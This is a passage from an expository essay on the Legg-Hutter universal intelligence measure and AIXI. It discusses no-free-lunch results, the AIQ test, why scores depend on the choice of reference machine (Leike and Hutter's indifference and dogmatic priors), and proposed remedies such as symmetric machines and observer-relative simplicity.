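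Weighting by simplicity helps much less in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, gave each function a weight proportional to 2^(−K) and counted how many options an algorithm tries before it finds the best one. They proved that algorithms then differ in average performance, but that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm does much better than random search.

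We can see why by adapting Putnam's construction. Take any short program that searches a row of a million boxes, and put a single coin in the box it opens last. This arrangement has a short description, the program plus "the last box it opens", so its weight depends on the length of the program and not on the number of boxes. If the weight is 1 in 10,000, the program opens at least 100 boxes on average when there are a million, and at least 100,000 when there are a billion. Its average search time grows in proportion to the number of boxes, as it does for random search. This is the kind of limit on computable agents that Legg and Hutter had wondered about, although it concerns search and not Υ itself.

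### Hibbard's finite version

Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) constructs a version of the measure that gives every agent the same score. Its environments are finite-state machines, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards. If these are 0, 0.5 and 1, an agent that learns well and an agent that acts at random both score 0.5.

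For any state and action, each machine that gives a reward of 0 for that action in that state has a counterpart that gives 1 there and is otherwise identical. An agent behaves the same way on both machines until it takes that action, and it cannot use what it then learns because the state never recurs. Each possible reward is therefore equally common in every round, whatever the agent does.

Weighting all environments equally would not be enough to make all agents score the same. Suppose a machine has one state and two buttons, and each button always gives a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four such machines. An agent that always presses left averages 0.5 per round across them. An agent that tries left first and switches to right if left gives 0 averages 0.5 in the first round and 0.75 in every later round, because three of the four machines have a button that gives 1. The second agent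 can use what it learned in the first round because the machine returns to the same state.

Hibbard argues that our universe never repeats a state either, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People learn anyway because new situations resemble old ones, and equal weights remove this resemblance. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. He suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers describe much of the physical world.

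### Turning the measure into a test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns Υ into a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). The test avoids computing K by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so a plain average over the sampled programs already favours short ones. An earlier test that computed complexity had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

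Legg and Veness wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. In each round the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, since there is no general way to know whether it would finish. It runs each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

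They tested six agents, nearly all of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the random agent scored lowest. Next came an agent that ignored its observations and chose the action with the best average reward. Three versions of Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how much long-term reward to expect from each action after each observation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures, scored highest. It did not come first in shorter runs, apparently because its more complicated model takes longer to learn. Letting it simulate more futures raised its score.

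The order matched what Legg and Veness had expected, which shows that the test works as designed. But MC-AIXI approximates the agent defined to have the highest Υ, so its top score is only weak evidence that the test measures intelligence. The results changed little when Legg and Veness altered details of the language, such as the number of symbols on the tape.

In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed another test, which they called "anytime" because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate. The estimate improves the longer the test runs. They meant the test to suit people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. Like AIQ, it samples environments.

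Both of them then joined a team that compared people with a Q-learning program in 2011. The environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, people did no better than the program. They suspect that such random patterns suit algorithms better than people, and they object that the environments no longer came from a universal machine, which makes the test very different from Υ. But the result also fits Legg and Hutter's doubt about how highly people would score. Tiny abstract environments leave out most of what people are good at, such as using language and judging what other people want, and this explains the result better than the idea that a small table of numbers is as intelligent as a person.

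None of the agents in these experiments was a large language model, so the scores don't show how today's systems would rank. A language model could take the AIQ test, since it would only have to read an observation and a reward and reply with an action. But a test of 10,000 programs at 100,000 rounds each requires a billion actions, which would take a person about 32 years at one action a second.

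### Environments nobody will meet

Legg and Veness examined some of their sampled environments and found that programs with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with around 30 seemed incomprehensible. An agent's score on Υ depends heavily on environments like these, which nobody will ever encounter. Skill at nursing adds almost nothing to the score, because simulating a realistic hospital ward would take a very long program.

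Even if a ward needed only 1,000 bits, about as much as one sentence of text, its weight would be roughly 10⁻³⁰¹, and an agent that failed there completely would lose nothing detectable from its score. Hibbard makes the general point that, for any margin, however small, a finite number of environments determines an agent's score to within that margin. A few lucky choices in the simplest environments can therefore outweigh real skill in complicated ones.

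Legg and Hutter consider the measure's breadth a virtue because it avoids judging machines by the abilities that one species or culture happens to value. They argue that a very high score requires good performance in most simple environments and reasonable performance in many complex ones. No known law of physics is uncomputable, so they expect an agent with such a score to do well in our universe.

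An agent that earns a high universal intelligence score by learning quickly in any environment could plausibly surpass people at medicine or engineering. But the score alone does not guarantee this, because an agent could come close to the maximum by mastering the few environments with the most weight and failing everywhere else. Testing whether a machine surpasses people in such fields still requires a list of tasks that people care about.

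Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count for more at all. Occam's razor recommends short answers, but the programs in Υ are the questions, and he thinks longer programs are harder questions. An examiner would not normally give most of the marks for the easiest questions. With infinitely many environments, the weights have to shrink towards zero, but his finite version can give complex environments more weight than simple ones.

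Legg and Hutter's distinction between complexity and difficulty answers part of this objection, because an environment with a long program can be trivially easy. A short program can also pose a very hard problem, for example by multiplying two large random prime numbers and rewarding the agent for finding them from the product. The measure gives more weight to problems that are easy to state, whether or not they are easy to solve. Most problems at work take longer to state because they involve particular people, places and things.

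### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence as good decision-making in many environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They call simplicity a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They add that scientists find both simplicity and complexity in nature, where elementary particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals. They also object to choosing one hypothesis when several fit the evidence.

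Their main example is missing data. In July 2025, 67.1 per cent of households responded to the survey behind the US government's employment figures. The simplest assumption is that the households that did not respond resemble those that did. Surveying more households at the same response rate would never test this assumption, and its simplicity does not make it true.

Some of these criticisms do not apply to Υ. Kolmogorov complexity gives "simple" an exact meaning once we have chosen a reference machine, although that choice brings its own problems. The measure also gives every computable environment some weight instead of picking one hypothesis. An intricate object can have a short program. A few lines of code generate the digits of π, which look patternless, and a short list of laws might likewise produce a universe full of galaxies and mammals.

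The claim that simple environments are more likely is harder to defend. Everitt and colleagues argue that if some unknown program generates the problems we face, treating all programs alike is more natural than treating all functions alike. If each bit of the program is then chosen by coin toss, simpler environments get more weight. But we have no evidence that the program for our universe was chosen in anything like this way, so that assumption also needs defending.

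Rathmanner and Hutter appeal to experience, saying that our world is clearly full of structure and that everyone, including scientists, relies on a bias towards simplicity. This shows that people share the bias and that it has served them well so far, but it would be circular to infer from this that it will continue to do so.

A defender of Υ can avoid the dispute by treating the weights as a rule for scoring agents, not as a claim about which environments are likely. Dominitz and Manski's objection then does not apply to the definition. Legg and Hutter's argument from intelligence tests supports this reading, since they hold that intelligent agents should apply Occam's razor and that a measure should reward them for it, even when the simplest hypothesis turns out to be wrong. But on this reading, a high score alone gives no reason to expect success in the real world.

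## Why the measure depends on the choice of reference machine, and attempts to fix that

Υ weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on which universal Turing machine runs the program, so each reference machine gives a different Υ. Legg and Veness call this "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. Hibbard pointed it out in 2009, and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how severe it can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

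### The invariance theorem

For measuring complexity, the choice of machine often matters little. Suppose U and V are two universal machines. Since U can run any program, somebody can write an interpreter for it, a program that makes U behave like V. If the interpreter has c bits, putting it in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output. So for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

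The constant c is the length of the interpreter, so it is the same for every x. Another interpreter gives a similar limit in the opposite direction. This result is the *invariance theorem*. In the telephone example, the interpreter is a glossary of the tiling trade, and a tiler who has read it once can follow any later call.

If the interpreters are 2,000 bits long, the complexity of a billion-bit film can differ between two machines by at most 2,000 bits, which is negligible. But a difference of 2,000 bits is very large for an object that one machine can produce with a ten-bit program.

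The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine affects prediction. When Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine changes the complexity by at most a constant, so it raises this limit by at most a constant, even if the sequence never ends. Leike and Hutter conclude that compression and prediction work on any universal machine. But the limit can be useless at the start of a sequence. If every program on a machine is longer than m bits, the limit doesn't rule out a mistake on every one of the first m digits.

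### Why the theorem does not rescue an agent

Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so adding c bits to K divides the weight by 2^c. Two extra bits divide it by four, and 2,000 extra bits divide it by a number with 603 digits.

In the earlier example, environment A had a one-bit program and environment B a three-bit program. A second reference machine could swap these lengths, and this two-bit change to each program is enough to reverse a ranking.

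| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected reward in B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score if A weighs 1/2 and B 1/8 | 0.4625 | 0.1625 |
| Score if A weighs 1/8 and B 1/2 | 0.1625 | 0.4625 |

These scores leave out all other environments, which could in principle change the order. Alexander and Pedersen's *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* uses a construction that rules this out. Let 1 be the program for A and 001 the program for B. If a program starts with 0001, the machine runs the rest of it as an ordinary universal machine would. The new machine is still universal, but every other environment now needs four extra bits, so together they weigh at most 1/16. They can change the gap between the agents by at most 0.0625, and the gap is 0.3, so Agent 1 must score higher. If we swap the programs for A and B,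 Agent 2 must score higher, although the swap changes the program lengths of A and B by only two bits each and leaves all the others the same.

AIXI's starting beliefs also depend on the reference machine, and experience may not correct them. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted, so the data gradually correct a bad starting weight. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. For example, someone who is convinced that a bridge will collapse never crosses it, and so never finds out that it is safe. AIXI learns to accurately predict the value of the actions it takes, but it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. Some actions also can't be undone, so an agent that makes a bad first move may lose access to everything it would have learned later.

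### A machine that scrambles actions

Leike and Hutter's first bad machine is for an agent that cares about only the first m rounds. Suppose the agent has two buttons. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key, with one bit for each round. If a round's bit is 1, the machine swaps the buttons in that round, and if it is 0, it doesn't. The machine runs the rest of the program in the usual way.

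Suppose m = 1 and environment A is treated as a single button press, where left gives a reward of 0.9 and right gives 0.1. On the new machine, A's old program has two versions, one with a 0 in front and one with a 1. The version with a 1 swaps the two rewards. Both versions are one bit longer than the original program, so they have equal weight, and each button has an expected reward of 0.5.

If the agent cares about 100 rounds, each program splits into 2¹⁰⁰ equally weighted versions, one for each key, which sets the rounds where the two buttons are swapped. Whatever the agent presses, the keys turn it into every possible sequence of presses equally often. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so any policy is optimal for AIXI. Leike and Hutter call the resulting weights the *indifference prior*. With more than two buttons, the key rotates them instead of swapping them.

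The indifference prior gives every computable environment some weight and gives shorter programs more. Yet all policies get the same score under it, as they did in Hibbard's finite version of the measure, so unequal weights alone are not enough to avoid a no-free-lunch result.

The construction is fragile because it depends on m. If the agent takes one more round into account while the machine stays the same, the machine doesn't scramble the agent's action in that round, and the proof fails.

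### A machine that punishes disobedience

The second construction, the *dogmatic prior*, doesn't need a fixed lifetime. It works for any computable policy π, however foolish. It starts with the weights of an ordinary machine, which together describe a mixture of environments, and adds a special environment that behaves exactly like this mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, the special environment gives it a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

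The new prior puts a weight of 1/2 on the special environment and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. While the agent obeys, the special environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so the agent's probabilities for them stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε) respectively.

Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the most an agent can expect from any point on is 1. If it departs from π, it gets nothing in the special environment and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture. If it obeys, it can expect at least V(π), the reward that π would bring in the ordinary mixture from that point on. So whenever V(π) is greater than ε,

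value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < V(π) ≤ value of obeying

With ε = 0.01, for example, the special environment has a probability of about 99 per cent, and departing from π is worth at most 0.0099. A policy that earns 2 per cent of the possible reward therefore looks better to the agent than any departure from it. Suppose one slot machine pays out 2 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, and π is "always play the first". AIXI will keep playing the first as long as it expects more than 1 per cent from it. It predicts its poor winnings correctly, but it never tries the second machine and so never finds out whether switching would be punished.

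Leike and Hutter give a similar example with prediction. An agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets only every third digit right. AIXI with this prior copies π and earns a third of the possible reward, while an agent that tossed a coin would earn half on average. AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because punishment in later rounds then doesn't affect its choices.

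### What follows for the scores

AIXI has the highest score on the measure that uses its own reference machine. For any computable policy, we can choose a dogmatic universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the rewards matter, so the policy's score under that prior can be as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes the policy of doing nothing.

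AIXI can also come close to last. If we keep the measure fixed but build AIXI on a different machine, one that is dogmatic about a terrible policy, it will score almost as low as any agent can. Alternatively, we can keep AIXI and choose a measure on which it does badly. For example, if AIXI's first action is to press left, the measure can put 99 per cent of its weight on an environment where pressing left first brings a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action brings the full reward for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different button scores at least 0.99. With 99.9 per cent of the weight on this environment, no policy scores between 0.001 and 0.999.

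A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it over the class of all computable environments. Any rival that dominated a policy π would have to choose a different action from π after some shared history. But there is an environment that reproduces this history and then gives full reward forever if the agent takes π's action, and nothing otherwise. π beats the rival in this environment, so the rival does not dominate π. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain one history and one action.

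The search theorem also ruled out dominance, but only over the set of all functions. The result here covers all computable environments and requires no averaging or assumption about weights. If two policies choose differently after some history that both can reach, and early enough to affect their rewards, each earns more reward than the other in some environment. A universal prior can put nearly all its weight on either environment, so either policy can rank above the other.

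### How much the bad machines prove

These theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that anybody would choose one by accident, or that two ordinary programming languages would rank sensible agents very differently. Leike and Hutter say we should consider both machines unnatural. The first has no program of m bits or fewer, and the second has one favoured policy built into it.

There is little evidence about more ordinary machines. The AIQ test gave a sensible ranking on BF, the first and only reference machine Legg and Veness tried. They take some hope from this but admit that it is a single data point. They also tried making small changes to BF, but this tests only machines that are already close to each other.

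The theorems also apply beyond AIXI. Leike and Hutter say that a dogmatic prior can mislead any agent that updates a weighted mixture of environments that respond to its actions, if we can choose the weights freely. They note one important exception, which is that an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes eventually does as well as possible, whatever its starting weights, in environments where it can always return to any state it has left. No mistake is permanent in these environments, which supports the idea that irreversible actions cause much of the trouble.

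Calling the bad machines unnatural doesn't solve the problem, because there is no agreed definition of a natural machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* points out that asking what makes a machine natural is the same as asking which properties make a programming language desirable in itself, as opposed to convenient or pleasant to read.

### Looking for a natural machine

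Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They suggested limiting the machine's state-symbol complexity, which is roughly the size of its table of rules. A Turing machine's table has one entry for each combination of internal state and tape symbol, so a small table leaves little room for a hidden bias. Legg and Hutter also expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents.

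The second remark is plausible if such an agent does well in every environment that any simple machine weights heavily. It then nearly dominates its rivals on the environments that matter, so changing the weights cannot easily overturn its lead. But the measure is robust only if the agent has this property, which the measure doesn't guarantee. The size limit has a different weakness. Only finitely many machines fit under any limit, so the interpreters between them have a maximum length, but if that maximum is even 100 bits, weights can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Counting states and symbols is also only one way to measure a machine's size, and another notation might make different machines look small.

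A related idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. By their own figures, the rule would also miss some bad machines. The scrambling machine needs m extra bits to run the ordinary machine, so the rule excludes it for a long lifetime. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits to do the same, or seven bits for ε = 0.01. The ordinary machine's interpreter for the dogmatic machine must include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short. A strict enough rule would at least weaken the dogma. If it allowed only one bit, ε could be no smaller than 1/2, and the agent would obey the policy only while it expected more than half of the possible reward.

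Markus Müller made a more ambitious attempt in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010). Random bits fed to a universal computer may happen to begin with an interpreter for another computer, which it then emulates. Short interpreters come up more often, so computers that are easy to emulate are emulated more often. If we repeatedly moved at random from each computer to one it emulates, and the share of time spent at each settled to a fixed value, those values would measure how natural each computer is without any reference machine.

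Müller proved that the hops between computers never settle. The process is transient, meaning that the hops eventually stop returning to any given computer. The process can settle if we restrict it to certain sets of computers, but this doesn't single out a natural set. Given any set that works, we can systematically relabel the outputs, so that each string stands for another, and get a different set that works just as well.

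Hibbard argued in 2009 that the measure is biased unless we restrict which universal machines may serve as the reference. Requiring a minimum length for every program would limit the weight of any single environment, but the scrambling machine would still pass this test because it has no short programs. A hostile designer could also get round it by splitting one heavily weighted trap into thousands of slightly different traps with long programs.

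### Machines that treat reward and punishment alike

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, add a condition with a clear rationale, which is that the reference machine be symmetric. They let rewards be negative as well as positive, so every environment has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. A machine is symmetric if the shortest programs for an environment and its mirror image always have the same length. Their proof that symmetric machines exist gives a mechanical way to convert any machine into one.

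On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. It behaves the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, where the rewards are reversed, and the two have equal weight, so its scores cancel. An agent that reliably seeks punishment gets the negative of its reward-seeking counterpart's score. The AIQ test reversed rewards for much the same reason.

Symmetry rules out the swapped example. If we rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1, environment A gives a reward of 0.8 for left and −0.8 for right, and B gives the reverse, so B is the mirror image of A. A symmetric machine has to give them equal weight, so Agent 1 and Agent 2, each of which always presses the same button, both score 0.

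Even a symmetric reference machine can favour one agent over another. Suppose there are two buttons, and in each round one gives a reward and the other an equal penalty. In a steady environment the rewarding button never changes, and in an alternating one it changes every round. Mirror images of steady environments are steady, and mirror images of alternating ones are alternating, so a symmetric machine can still favour either kind. One agent repeats its last action after a reward and switches after a penalty. From the second round on, it is rewarded every time in a steady environment and penalised every time in an alternating one. An agent with the opposite habit gets the opposite results. Which agent scores higher depends on which kind of environment has the shorter programs on the reference machine.

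*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes symmetry as a property that may be desirable in itself, while conceding that such properties are elusive. It argues that a weak and a strong version of symmetry are equivalent, which gives some reason to think that the property is not an accident of definition. Symmetry usefully gives zero a meaning, but it leaves almost all of the choice of weights open.

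### Changing the score or the agent

Another approach keeps the reference machine but changes the numbers used in the measure. Alexander and Pedersen describe a "Garden of Eden" environment in which an agent receives a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. Suppose one agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking that action in each round, and another has a 99 per cent chance. After ten rounds, the first still has its reward about 90 per cent of the time, while the second has almost certainly lost it. But over infinitely many rounds both lose it with probability 1, so both have an expected total of 0.

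Alexander and Pedersen build a machine that is symmetric except for this one environment and its mirror image. For agents that ignore their rewards, all the other environments cancel out, and the score is a quarter of their expected total in the Garden of Eden. Both agents therefore score 0, although one is plainly better.

Their solution uses hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely small quantities. In effect, it keeps the whole series of scores after one round, two rounds, three rounds and so on, instead of only the limit. The careful agent is ahead at every stage after the start, so its hyperreal score is higher. This breaks ties in the ordinary score, but it can't correct for a bad reference machine. The hyperreal score still depends on the machine and is always infinitely close to the ordinary score on that machine, so an agent with a higher ordinary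 score also has a higher hyperreal score.

Alexander had already proposed dropping program lengths altogether. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists dependence on the reference machine among the problems with Υ and offers ways to compare agents without one. It treats the comparison as an election, with a rule for which sets of voters count as a majority. Mathematicians can prove that suitable rules exist but can't construct one. Different rules can give different winners, so the comparison still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of the rule instead of the machine.

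We could instead fix the agent. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration, because an agent that values early rewards has to start exploiting its beliefs before it has learned much. They cite BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores more. In every computable environment, the gap between its expected reward and the best it could still get, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, whichever reference machine determines its starting weights.

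The phrase "could still get" weakens this guarantee. An agent that explores by jumping into a pit it can never climb out of soon does as well as is possible from the bottom, and the guarantee counts this as success. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Leike and Hutter list the other known standards of optimality and find that each is trivial, impossible, inapplicable or dependent on the reference machine. Better exploration also doesn't change Υ, which would still rank BayesExp differently on different reference machines.

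### Simplicity from an observer's point of view

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative instead of looking for a machine that is natural for everyone. They define it relative to an *information vantage point*, which means all the information an observer already has access to. An observer should favour explanations that a short program can produce with the help of that information.

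For example, *Hamlet* can be specified by its full text or, more briefly, by a compressed file. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and someone who knows where to find a copy needs only its title. The play is the same length in each case, but some readers can get it from a shorter description than others. Similarly, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is easy to refer to now but was not in 1960. More data does not always help. A library of every possible book would be useless, because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book.

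Formally, the vantage point is a reference computer U with access to a store of data q. Solomonoff induction on this system predicts by running random programs that can consult q. Call its total loss on a sequence of data L(q), and the total loss of some rival predictor L(p), where p is the rival's code. The loss for each digit is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the predictor gave to that digit, so a probability of one half costs one bit. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that

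L(q) − L(p) ≤ I(p : data, given q) + constant

The difference on the left is the regret, the amount by which the rival does better. I is the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in q, measured as the number of bits by which access to p reduces the complexity of the data for someone who has q.

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the rival's code happens to contain the results. The rival loses nothing and the predictor loses about 1,000 bits. But I is also about 1,000 bits, because the rival already had the results. Another theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can reliably create such information. An engineer who wants to write a much better predictor must therefore already have some information about the data that q lacks.

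This improves on a simpler limit, which allows the regret to grow with the whole complexity of the rival's code. If that code contained a million random bits, the simpler limit would allow a large regret, but I would stay small because those bits are unrelated to the data.

The proposal still needs a reference computer. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest one that everybody can agree on, with interpreters for other machines stored in q, so that using a different machine requires only a short pointer. They argue that the choice of U then matters little. I think this is the most convincing of the proposals, because an observer's information is a fact about the observer, whereas no fact about the world determines which Turing machine to use. But two observers with different information will still differ on which explanations are simple.

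An observer must also choose how to use the past. Suppose it has seen a long run of 0s. If it treats the run as the beginning of the sequence to predict, the probability of a 1 next shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If it treats the run as background information in q and begins a fresh sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run was. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the two methods are judged against different rivals, so neither is simply correct. Starting afresh limits the regret for each new episode separately, while continuing gives a better limit on the total regret.

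### The limit to prediction, and Sterkenburg's doubts

The bound depends on scoring predictions as probabilities, which lets a predictor hedge. Suppose it must instead name each digit as 0 or 1, and we count its mistakes. On a 1,000-digit sequence built by Putnam's method it makes 1,000 mistakes, while one of two trivial rivals, "always 0" or "always 1", makes at most 500. Both rivals have very short programs with almost no information about the data, so the bound fails badly. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that we should not expect to meet this sequence, because no computer could construct it. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a different bound would cover such cases.

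Actions are like named digits in this respect. A forecaster can give rain a probability of 60 per cent, but a walker has to take an umbrella or leave it at home. Actions also change what happens next, while the bound compares two predictors on the same data, so the bound gives no protection against the dogmatic prior. If q contains a false warning that disobedience leads to disaster, a predictor that sees people disobey safely will soon discount it, but an agent that obeys may never see that evidence. The proposal improves the foundations of prediction but does not solve the problems that Leike and Hutter found with Υ and AIXI.

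Ebtekar and colleagues list the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, who wrote with Grünwald about learning relative to a model, among those who dispute Solomonoff induction's status as a gold standard. They also credit him when they ask what data are supposed to be simple relative to, and why that should matter. In a 2016 paper, Sterkenburg argued that the method does not justify Occam's razor, because its apparent preference for simplicity is really an assumption that the data come from a computable source.

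The mathematics of mixtures supports him. If a predictor averages the predictions of many experts and gives one of them a starting weight w, its regret against that expert is at most log(1/w), whatever the data. This holds for any positive weights, including weights that favour long programs. With a weight of 1/1,024, the regret is at most ten bits whether the expert has a short program or a long one. So the guarantee alone gives no reason to prefer short programs.

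Ebtekar and colleagues can concede this, because their claim covers only rivals accessible from the same vantage point. Their claim resembles the kind of justification that Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend, with q in place of the model.

### Choosing a machine as choosing weights

A reference machine's program lengths determine the weights in Υ, but we can also choose the weights first and design a machine that produces them. To give one environment a weight of 1/2 and another 1/8, we can assign the first a one-bit program and the second a three-bit program. Ebtekar and colleagues point out more generally that we can read any set of probabilities as a preference for simplicity, by giving likelier things shorter codes. Every computable environment must still have some positive weight, and a program must be able to approximate the weights from below. These restrictions barely limit the weights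 on a finite list of tasks. For example, we can give a hundred chosen environments almost any weights that add up to less than 1.

Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a task weighting, as the hospital and the embassy did when they compared systems A and B. The hospital could explain why diagnosis mattered to it. Someone who picks BF as the reference machine also sets a weight for every environment, but those weights are hard to see because they depend on the lengths of programs that nobody has written out.

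Fixing the machine in advance would not make the weights match what anyone cares about, though a defender of Υ could argue that it makes the test harder to rig, just as drawing up a task list in advance does.
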